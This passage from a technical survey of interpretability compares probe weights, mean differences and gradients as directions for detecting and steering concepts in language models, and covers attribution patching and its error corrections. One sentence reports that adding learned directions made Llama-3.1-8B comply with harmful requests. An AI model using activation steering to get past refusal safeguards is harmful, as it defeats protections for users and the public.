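Like the earlier truth probe that cancelled an unrelated feature, a filter can put large weights on channels that contain no signal. In one of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel carries information about the class. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The discriminant is (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel. Scoring with (1, 2) instead of (1, 0) leaves the gap between the class means at 3 but reduces the variance within a class from 1.02 to 0.42. When noise pushes the first channel up, the second tends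 to go down, so adding twice the second removes part of the noise.

Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data recovers its pattern, up to a scale factor. For the discriminant, the result is the mean difference. The covariance of all the activations together, Σ_h, consists of the spread within the classes and the gap between them:

Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π) ΔμΔμᵀ

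where π is the share of positive examples. Applying this to the discriminant gives

Σ_h Σ⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The factor in square brackets is positive, so it changes only the vector's length. The discriminant is therefore a reading vector, and the mean difference is the matching displacement. This is the earlier conversion formula, v = M⁻¹w, with M set to the inverse covariance of the activations.

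In simulations with 64 channels and a known pattern, the weights of an ordinary logistic classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76. The patterns recovered from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99, even though the classifiers' weights looked very different. The recovery relies on the signal being uncorrelated with everything else in the data, so any other process that rises and falls with the signal also appears in the pattern.

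Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in image classifiers. They stamped a date and time on some photographs of skin lesions and measured how adding the stamp to an image changed its activations. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, the mean difference was closer to that change than a linear classifier's weights were, but the classifier's weights were better at separating stamped from unstamped images. They found the same result on two other datasets.

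### Testing the directions in between

A pattern describes how activations differ between classes, and the model might still respond weakly to a push along it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on a whole family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is small, Σ dominates the bracket and w_λ is close to the discriminant, but as λ becomes very large, Σ hardly matters and w_λ points along Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker used 13 values of λ, as well as Δμ itself. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because the raw variances range from about 0.01 in Llama to several thousand in Gemma. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the direction at the smallest λ is only a substitute for the true discriminant.

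The three models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are labelled true or false, and for sentiment, 2,000 Yelp reviews. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. To score it for steering, they added it to the activations. For truthfulness, they then measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the best false one. For sentiment, they wrote "Overall, the experience was" after the start of a review and measured the shift in odds from words like "terrible" to words like "great".

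The shared limit on side effects was the KL divergence that a small push along the mean difference caused on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. This ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept.

The table gives the best values of λ for each purpose. Where it gives a range, the results for the values in that range were indistinguishable from the best result in this data. The gains compare a direction chosen on one half of the held-out data with the mean difference on the other half.

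| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering gain over mean difference | Gain with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 1% | 4% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 10% | 8% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 7% | 87% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 31% | 3% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 56% | 31% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 27% | −1% |

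In all six cases, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the mean differences barely separated the classes, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering along them still changed the output.

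How much less effective it is to steer with a probe than with the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker can explain most of this by assuming that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. Directions near the probe end have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ. They disturb neutral text a little less, so the allowance permits a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this does not make up for the weaker alignment. Predictions from these two quantities followed the measured steering curves closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. However, they underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen, and most effects in Gemma, so some components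 perpendicular to Δμ must also steer.

The separation between probing and steering also held when the experiment was varied. The 59 of 60 combinations mentioned earlier come from repeating the experiment at ten depths in each model. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the best directions for probing and for steering did not overlap. The separation also held when activations were rotated towards a direction instead of having it added, in the four cases where rotation used up the allowance.

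The 27 to 56% gains for sentiment are much less certain. In the main experiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker took the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen (last column). The one large gain in that column, 87% for truthfulness in Gemma, arose mainly because the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when they removed an instruction from the prompt. Gains for truthfulness also appeared at some layers but not at others. The mean difference is therefore the better default for steering, but this experiment does not establish a reliable optimum between it and the probe.

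The methods differed less clearly on a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 factual questions six times, then took the mean difference between questions it never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly at least once. Steering along this direction made the models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction with the same side effect. Among wrong answers that it kept repeating, they rose by only 2 to 5 points. The probe produced fewer abstentions than the mean difference in Llama, but about as many in Qwen and Gemma. All of these results come from three models and a few datasets. The truthfulness and sentiment results measure changes in probability, which may not change the answer a model gives.

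### Carrying directions from one model to another

Reading vectors and displacements also need different treatment when a researcher moves them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, and a separate map back. A displacement v in A becomes M_AB v in B, where M_AB is the matrix of the forward map. A probe w has to go the other way round. To score an activation h_B from model B, one maps it back into A and applies w there:

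w·(M_BA h_B) = (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B

The transferred probe is therefore M_BAᵀw, from the transpose of the reverse map.

Two concepts and three models give twelve transfers. The probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC that the receiving model's own probe achieved. The mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of the 12 transfers. Both transferred much worse under the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma as if they were displacements, the probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC. Mean differences carried out of Gemma as if they were probes kept almost none of the steering effect, compared with 62 to 81% under the right rule.

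The evidence only suggests that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. AUROC has a ceiling, which inflates the probes' results. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and came out ahead in 9 transfers instead of 11. Nine of the twelve transfers were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering.

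### Principal components of differences

*Representation engineering*, a method from 2023, starts with contrast pairs too, but applies principal component analysis to the differences instead of averaging them. For differences dᵢ, the first component is the unit vector u that maximises

Σᵢ (u·dᵢ)² = n [(u·d̄)² + variance of u·dᵢ]

where d̄ is the mean of the n differences. If all pairs differ in much the same way, the first term dominates and u is close to the mean difference. Otherwise u moves towards the direction in which the pairs disagree most, which may have nothing to do with the concept. Standard software subtracts d̄ before it starts, and then only the second term remains. The formula also gives the same value for u and −u, so the researcher still needs labels to decide which way is "more".

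The method has an advantage when differences cancel. *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, which steers a network that generates particle-physics data, observes that individual pairs can respond strongly while their mean stays small. If half the pairs differ by +d and half by −d, the mean difference is zero, but the first component still lies along d.

This seems to matter little for ordinary concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) compared several methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In all three, its version of representation engineering scored 0.5 to 6.4 points lower (out of 100) than the plain mean difference for both personality traits and emotions.

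### Confounds in the contrast

A mean difference includes in full everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, and steering with it adds all of this to the model's activations. A probe, by contrast, can give little weight to a feature that varies widely within each class.

Xenos and colleagues measured how much a deliberately introduced confound harms steering vectors. They built vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, once from texts on a normal mix of topics and once from a set in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. The skewed set cut the score of a mean-based vector by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. The vector had become mostly a topic vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic direction. Removing the topic direction restored the score to 0.583.

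That repair requires knowing the confound. Xenos and colleagues' own method does not, but it needs examples of several other concepts. It finds directions along which activations are large for the target concept and small for the others, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along those directions. It uses covariance to discard directions, whereas the discriminant uses covariance to reweight them. With the skewed set, the method lost 12% of its score instead of 46%, and it steered better than the plain mean difference in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

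The confound can also be the model's own answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked models whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct always chose "entailment". It correctly accepted that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". Yuan and Vlachos took the mean difference between successful and failed cases at a late layer and added it on the contradiction questions only, which raised accuracy on those questions from zero to 100%.

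When Yuan and Vlachos added the same vector on questions that the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. Succeeding on a contradiction had almost always meant answering "contradiction", so the vector had captured the label rather than improved the model's reasoning. The first principal component failed in the same way, with accuracy falling to 44.2%. Checks on unrelated tasks would not have revealed the problem, since those tasks do not use the two labels. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures within each label before subtracting, which would remove this confound.

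### No information from later layers

Δμ and Σ are averages over activations at one layer, so even with a perfectly balanced contrast they depend only on the layers up to that point. Replacing all the later layers would leave every direction in Sadeghi and Becker's family unchanged, but could completely change the effect of adding that direction.

How well two classes separate in the activations is an imperfect guide to how well steering will work. Braun found that behaviours were easier to steer when their classes separated well along the mean difference, but Gemma's mean differences were effective despite separating the classes poorly. The mismatch is clearer across layers. At layer 10 of Llama's 32, the mean difference for truthfulness raised the true answer's margin by 0.455 nats, and at layer 28 by only 0.011, while the best probe's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.946 to 0.937. The mean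 difference for sentiment, built in the same way, had its largest effect at layer 28 of all the layers tested. Sadeghi and Becker set the side-effect allowance separately for each layer, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable, but a fortyfold drop is too large for that alone to explain.

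## Gradients and the first-order Taylor estimate

Unlike mean differences and probe weights, the gradient of an output metric depends on the layers after the activation, because those layers determine how much a small change in the activation affects the output.

To derive the first-order estimate, suppose an activation h changes by δ, and imagine making the change gradually, so that the activation is h + tδ as t goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output metric m changes at the rate ∇m(h + tδ)·δ. Adding up these rates gives the exact effect:

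m(h + δ) − m(h) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(h + tδ)·δ dt

The first-order Taylor estimate treats the gradient as constant along the way and uses its value at the start:

m(h + δ) ≈ m(h) + ∇m(h)·δ

The estimate would be exact if all the later layers were linear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the estimate's error to nonlinearity in those layers.

The change δ can come from any intervention, not only from steering. For ablation, δ is −(v·h)v, so the estimated effect is

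−(v·h)(∇m·v)

Ablating a direction therefore has a large estimated effect only if the activation has a large component along that direction and the metric is sensitive to changes along it. A probe with weights v measures only the first factor.

### One backward pass instead of many patches

*Attribution patching* applies the estimate to the difference between a model's activations on two inputs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a sentence about John and Mary going to a store. The clean prompt ends with "John gave the bag to", and in the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag instead. The right answers are "Mary" and "John", so the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For each activation, the estimated effect of patching its clean value into the corrupted run is

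∇m(h_corrupted)·(h_clean − h_corrupted)

Ordinary activation patching needs a new run for every patch. The Taylor estimate needs only the activations from one clean and one corrupted run, plus the gradients from the corrupted run. Every patch starts from the same corrupted run, so one set of gradients works for all of them.

*Backpropagation*, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, finds the whole set in one backward pass. It starts at the output and works towards the input. If J is the Jacobian of a layer's output h_out with respect to its input h_in, then

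∇m(h_in) = Jᵀ∇m(h_out)

The calculation therefore uses each layer's gradient to compute the previous layer's. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has produced a gradient for every activation.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so activation patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, bringing the total for attribution patching to the equivalent of about four runs, a 30,000-fold speed-up. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then examine only the heads that matter.

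The estimated effect of patching a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. Estimates for heads in different layers cannot be summed this way, because patching an early head also changes the input to later ones.

According to Nanda, the estimate is decent for small parts of the model, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for an entire residual stream. Nanda therefore recommends using it to explore, then running real patches on the components with the largest estimates. Overlooking an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the real patches expose false alarms. Researchers usually look for steering directions in the residual stream, but a short step along one direction changes it much less than swapping in the activation from another prompt.

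*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and *AtP* (2024) reverse the patch by taking gradients on the clean run and estimating the effect of inserting corrupted values. This estimates whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, whereas Nanda's version estimates whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The 2023 paper scores connections between components instead of single activations, and averages the scores over many pairs of prompts.

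### The choice of output metric

A gradient-based score depends on which metric is differentiated. In Nanda's example, some parts of the model detect that a name should come next, and these should raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" about equally. They then have almost no effect on the difference between the two logits, so attribution patching on that metric gives them scores near zero. If the metric were the logit of "Mary" alone, the same parts could get high scores, and both results would be correct because they measure effects on different quantities.

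Even metrics that seem interchangeable can give different results. The gradient of a token's probability is

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

If only two tokens are possible, this simplifies to

∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) ∇(z₁ − z₂)

When only two tokens are plausible, the gradient of the first token's probability, p₁, is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p₁(1 − p₁). The two gradients therefore have the same direction but different lengths. The factor is 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p₁ is 0.99, so an average of probability gradients over many prompts gives the second kind of prompt about 1/25 as much weight as the first, all else being equal. With a third plausible token, the directions differ too.

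The choice of metric also affects real patching. Zhang and Nanda patched the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 XL on factual recall prompts and used a ratio to compare how strongly the last token of the subject stood out under each metric. When they corrupted the prompts by replacing words, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

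### An example in two dimensions

The best direction for detection can be nearly useless for steering, as a small example shows. Suppose activations have two coordinates and both classes are Gaussian, with means that differ by Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. Let the output metric be the first coordinate, m = h₁. Its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the first-order estimate is exact.

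The discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ is (0.25, 4), or (0.06, 1.00) when scaled to length one. To find the AUROC of a direction w, take one random example from each class. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the positive example scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the discriminant (0.25, 4), both w·Δμ and wᵀΣw equal 4.25, which gives Φ(1.46) = 0.93. The effect of a unit step along a direction is its dot product with the gradient.

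| Direction | AUROC | Effect of a unit step if m = h₁ | Effect of a unit step if m = h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient of h₁, (1, 0) | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of h₂, (0, 1) | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |

When m = h₁, the discriminant detects the concept best, followed by the mean difference and then the gradient of h₁. The order is reversed for steering. The discriminant relies on the second coordinate, where the classes overlap little, but that coordinate has no effect on the output. The gradient points along the first coordinate, where the classes overlap so much that it barely detects the concept.

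If the metric is instead the second coordinate, m = h₂, the activations and labels stay the same, and so do the discriminant and the mean difference. But the discriminant now steers better than the mean difference, 1.00 against 0.71, and the gradient is almost as good a detector as the discriminant. We can't tell from the class statistics which case applies. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that steering worked better with directions close to the mean difference is therefore an empirical fact about how three models use truthfulness and sentiment.

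For a given metric, no unit vector has a larger first-order effect than the gradient direction. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and assumes steps are compared by Euclidean length. It does not show that the gradient direction represents the concept of interest. For example, the gradient for the logit of "great" points towards whatever makes the model more likely to write "great", which could be a positive opinion of a film or a sentence about Alexander the Great.

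### Testing a probe's direction with a gradient

*Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced for image classifiers, combines a probe with a gradient. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's "zebra" output is sensitive to stripes. The researcher collects images of striped things and random images, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The *concept activation vector* v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so it has the direction of the probe's weights. For each zebra image, the researcher then calculates

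S = ∇m·v

where m is the network's score for "zebra". If v has length one, S is the first-order effect of a unit step along the probe's direction.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version in which the final score is the average of S over all images that the network classifies as zebras. A t-test compares this score with the score for random images, because even a meaningless direction will have some effect. The network does not need to have been trained on the label "striped", so researchers can choose concepts after training.

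TCAV measures something about the model that the probe alone cannot, but it uses the probe's weights as a displacement. In the example with m = h₁, the discriminant would give S = 0.06, so the output would appear to hardly depend on the concept. The mean difference, calculated from the same examples, would give 0.71. In the date-stamp experiments by Pahde and colleagues, the mean difference was closer than the classifier's weights to the real change in activations, which suggests that it is often the better choice of v.

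### Directions built from weights

Attribution patching uses gradients only to score parts of a model. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024) studies the gradients themselves as directions, and computes them from the model's weights with almost no data.

They begin with an *observable*, a weighted sum of the logits n·z. For the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", the vector n has a 1 for "she", a −1 for "he" and zeros elsewhere. Ignoring the final rescaling, the logits are z = W_U h, so

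n·z = n·(W_U h) = (W_Uᵀn)·h

The observable is the dot product of the last activation with W_Uᵀn, which here is the unembedding row for "she" minus the row for "he".

To carry the vector back through an attention head, Dunefsky and Cohan hold fixed the attention scores, which determine how much the head takes from each token. The head multiplies each token's activation by a matrix W_OV, so the vector for the head's input is (W_U W_OV)ᵀn. Each earlier head on the path contributes another matrix. Multilayer perceptrons are not linear, so for them the method uses a gradient at one chosen activation.

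Models also rescale activations before each attention or perceptron block, which is another nonlinear step. Leaving this step out hardly changed the directions in the tasks Dunefsky and Cohan studied. The cosine similarity between the directions computed with and without it was at least 0.998.

Comparing two such vectors can show whether two behaviours depend on the same information. If y₁ and y₂ read two observables, their *coupling coefficient* is

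C(y₁, y₂) = y₁·y₂ / ‖y₁‖²

For y₁ = (2, 0) and y₂ = (1, 1), the coefficient is 0.5, so the second score should be half the first on average. This prediction assumes that activations of a given length are spread evenly over all directions, but the experiments supported the prediction, especially for vectors with a high cosine similarity. Using these tools, Dunefsky and Cohan found that a model used the same features to predict both pronouns and occupations from a person's name, which helps explain gender bias in its predictions.

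Observable propagation did better than probes when labelled data were scarce, in tests on predicting pronouns, detecting programming languages and predicting political parties.

The method still needs an output metric, and each vector describes only one path through the model. Because the method holds attention scores fixed, the vector omits any effect that changing the activations would have on which tokens a head attends to. An ordinary backward pass includes these effects and sums over all paths, but its result is harder to attribute to particular components.

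### Gradients of a fitted predictor

Some methods use gradients without differentiating the language model at all. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a nonlinear probe called a *recursive feature machine* on activations and labels. The training alternates between two steps. The first fits a predictor f by kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training examples. The second calculates the gradient of f at each training activation hᵢ and forms the *average gradient outer product*:

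G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The next fit uses G to measure similarity, so that directions to which f was sensitive count for more. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of G becomes the direction for the concept. It is the unit vector u that maximises

uᵀGu = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(hᵢ)·u)²

and so the direction in which the predictor is most sensitive across the training examples.

These gradients are computed through the predictor that Beaglehole and colleagues fitted to labels, not through the language model's later layers. If f is linear, with f(h) = w·h + b, its gradient is w everywhere, so G is wwᵀ and its top eigenvector is the direction of w, the same direction an ordinary probe gives. In the two-dimensional example, the method would return the same direction whether the language model's output depended on h₁ or on h₂. Average gradient outer products should therefore be grouped with supervised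 probes, even though they use gradients.

As probes, recursive feature machines need as few as 64 labelled prompts and can find concepts that depend on several directions. In one test, Beaglehole and colleagues learned directions from hallucinated answers to questions and used them to detect hallucinations in general. With the best single layer, the recursive feature machine was 82.0% accurate, compared with 71.0% for logistic regression. On the question-answering data, logistic regression was slightly more accurate, at 92.8% compared with 91.6%.

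Beaglehole and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding these directions at every layer, which made it answer in Shakespearean English or comply with harmful requests. The evidence that the directions affect behaviour comes from these outputs, not the gradients.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of seven ways to choose a direction meant to make a model answer correctly more often. They included a probe's weights, a mean difference and the gradient of a probe's score. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions.

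A gradient can also pass through both a probe and part of the model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains probes to predict physical quantities, such as distances to objects, from the internal representation of a robot-control model. Differentiating the probe alone ignores how the model's action head, which turns the representation into movements, responds when the representation changes. Differentiating through the action head as well gives a direction that can steer the robot.

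### Activations and gradients as raw material

The experiments so far differ in their models, tasks and ways of computing a direction. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) varied these choices separately, using 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included choosing a pronoun, naming a city's country and looking up a value in a short list.

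Each example consists of a context and two possible next words, such as "he" and "she". Drechsel and Herbold compared three signals:

- activation values, taken after the model has read the word;
- activation gradients, which are gradients of the loss −ln p for that word with respect to the activation just before it;
- parameter gradients, which are gradients of the same loss with respect to the model's weights.

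For each signal, they subtracted the result for one word from the result for the other. With activation values, averaging these differences gives the usual mean difference. With activation gradients, each difference is

∇(−ln p_he) − ∇(−ln p_she) = ∇(z_she − z_he)

because the softmax denominator is the same for both words and cancels. The average is therefore the mean gradient of a logit difference over many contexts, which gives one fixed direction to use on new texts. With parameter gradients, the average is a change to the weights, so it edits the model and does not give a direction in activation space.

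Drechsel and Herbold combined each signal with two estimators, the plain average and a small encoder-decoder that compresses each signal into a single number and uses that number to predict the difference.

Their detection score is the lowest of up to four measures, including the AUROC against neutral text and against competing classes. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when they push towards and away from it. They limited the strength of each push so that a general language modelling score kept at least 99% of its original value.

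Across all ten models, averaged activation values gave the best detection, and averaged parameter gradients gave the strongest interventions. Averaged activation gradients had about twice the intervention effect of averaged activation values. Drechsel and Herbold also tested a logistic probe on five of the models and eight of the tasks. The table gives the mean scores for this subset, with intervention effects in percentage points of probability.

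| Signal | Estimator | Detection (out of 100) | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values | Logistic probe | 95.5 | 3.5 |
| Activation values | Average | 93.8 | 5.5 |
| Activation values | Encoder–decoder | 74.4 | 6.2 |
| Activation gradients | Average | 87.7 | 12.5 |
| Activation gradients | Encoder–decoder | 81.8 | 8.9 |
| Parameter gradients | Average | 87.3 | 14.1 |
| Parameter gradients | Encoder–decoder | 78.9 | 11.0 |

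The probe was the best detector but had the weakest effect on the output, much like the discriminant in the example with m = h₁. There were exceptions, such as when Mistral-7B had to name a city's country. In that task, the probe's weights shifted the probability by 43.0 points, compared with 33.3 for averaged activation gradients and 20.1 for averaged activation values. This resembles the example with m = h₂, where the direction that detects the concept best also steers well.

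Much of the gradients' advantage comes from two of the eight tasks: looking up a value in a list and working out which of two people received something. In the other six, averaged activation gradients shifted the probability by 8.0 points, and averaged activation values shifted it by 4.9. In the task of continuing a text in a particular language, no method in the table shifted the probability by more than 1.4 points in any model.

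The comparison also favours gradients in some ways. The intervention score measures the probability of the same words that define the loss, so the gradient methods learn from almost exactly the output on which Drechsel and Herbold test them. The test covers only that word, not effects on longer texts. For detection, however, each method uses its own signal, so a gradient-based detector needs a backward pass and a candidate next word, while a probe needs only the activation.

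Timing may explain part of the gap. The two versions of an example are identical until the chosen word appears, so their activations differ only from that word onwards, but an intervention has to act before the model chooses the word. Gradients avoid this problem because the loss compares both words at the position where the model predicts them.

To see how much the choice of position matters, Drechsel and Herbold used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn a large set of directions from activations without labels. They selected directions using activations either just before the word or at the word. Using the activations before the word raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still well below the scores of the gradient methods.

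The result for activation gradients also depends on the choice of layer. In the main comparison, Drechsel and Herbold usually used the single layer with the best detection score. When they used all layers at once, the advantage of activation gradients over activation values largely disappeared, while parameter gradients remained strongest. Using all layers improved interventions with activation values by 2.8 points on average and weakened those with activation gradients by 7.2. This is a reason to test layers individually when steering with an averaged gradient.

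Drechsel and Herbold built a hybrid that takes activation values as input and outputs a change learned from parameter gradients. It generally did better than the other encoder–decoders at both detection and intervention, but did not consistently beat the plain averages.

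## Errors in the Taylor estimate and how to correct them

The first-order estimate is inaccurate when the gradient changes between the starting activation h and the patched activation h + δ. The error is negligible for very small steps, but patching and steering often take large ones, and a model's later layers contain several functions whose slope changes quickly.

### Saturation, normalisation and cancellation

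A function is *saturated* where it is nearly flat. Suppose the output metric is the logistic function, m(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose also that the activation is h = 6 and a patch sets it to 0, so δ = −6. The metric falls from 0.998 to 0.500, a true effect of −0.498. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is −0.015, about 3% of the true effect. For the reverse patch, from 0 to 6, the slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, about three times the true effect.

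Attention heads contain the same function. A head scores earlier tokens by multiplying a *query* vector with each token's *key* vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. *AtP* points out that if only one key changes, that token's weight is a logistic function of its score. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradient is close to zero, even if the patch would make the head attend to a different token. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches changed attention a lot.

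Normalisation layers cause a different error. They divide an activation by a measure of its length, which turns (5, 0) into (1, 0) and (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the first activation with the second therefore changes the normalised activation by (−0.4, 0.8). At (5, 0), a small change in the first coordinate affects only the length, which the layer removes, so the derivative for that coordinate is zero and the first-order estimate is (0, 0.8). Nanda corrects this by treating the length as a constant, because activations from two prompts often have similar lengths but different directions. Dividing the displacement (−2, 4) by the constant length 5 gives the correct change, (−0.4, 0.8). This correction fails if a patch changes only the length. Going from (5, 0) to (10, 0) does not change the normalised activation, but the constant-length estimate is (1, 0).

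Effects can also cancel. Suppose a patch raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. A modest error on one path can therefore make a component with strong effects on two paths look irrelevant.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang split the error of the first-order estimate into two parts:

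m(h + δ) − m(h) − ∇m·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian at the starting activation, and Φ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. Halving the displacement cuts the Hessian term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

An activation with 4,096 coordinates has a Hessian with almost 17 million entries, but the correction depends only on the number δᵀHδ. A first backward pass computes the gradient g = ∇m and keeps a record of the calculation. Since g·δ is a single number, a second backward pass can differentiate it with respect to h to get the *Hessian-vector product* Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. In Pythia-410M, the procedure took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

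In the logistic example, adding the Hessian term of −0.044 brings the estimate to −0.059. This is four times the first-order estimate but only 12% of the true effect, because the curvature at 6 gives little information about the steep part of the function near 0.

For large displacements, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal sub-steps s = δ/K. Starting from h, the algorithm repeats three operations K times:

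1. Compute the gradient g and the Hessian-vector product Hs at the current activation.
2. Add g·s + ½ sᵀHs to a running total.
3. Move the activation by s.

The bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With six sub-steps, the estimate in the logistic example is −0.492, and the last two sub-steps, from 2 to 0, contribute −0.387 of this.

The same Hessian term can warn that a first-order estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang define a *reliability score* as its size relative to the estimate:

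R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇m·δ|)

A score near zero means the second-order term is small, and a score near one means it could double the estimate or cancel it. The logistic example has a score of 3.0, which is a clear warning, but the actual error is much larger, at about 33 times the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects or displacements.

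One proposal is to calculate the score for every component and correct only the flagged ones. Because the score already contains δᵀHδ, anyone who has calculated it can apply the one-step correction to every component without extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components need several sub-steps or a real patch.

### Results across models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, completing a range of years so that the second is later than the first, and completing factual statements. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. A dash means they considered that the method needed too much compute to run.

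| Model | Task | First order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 | Years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
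| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
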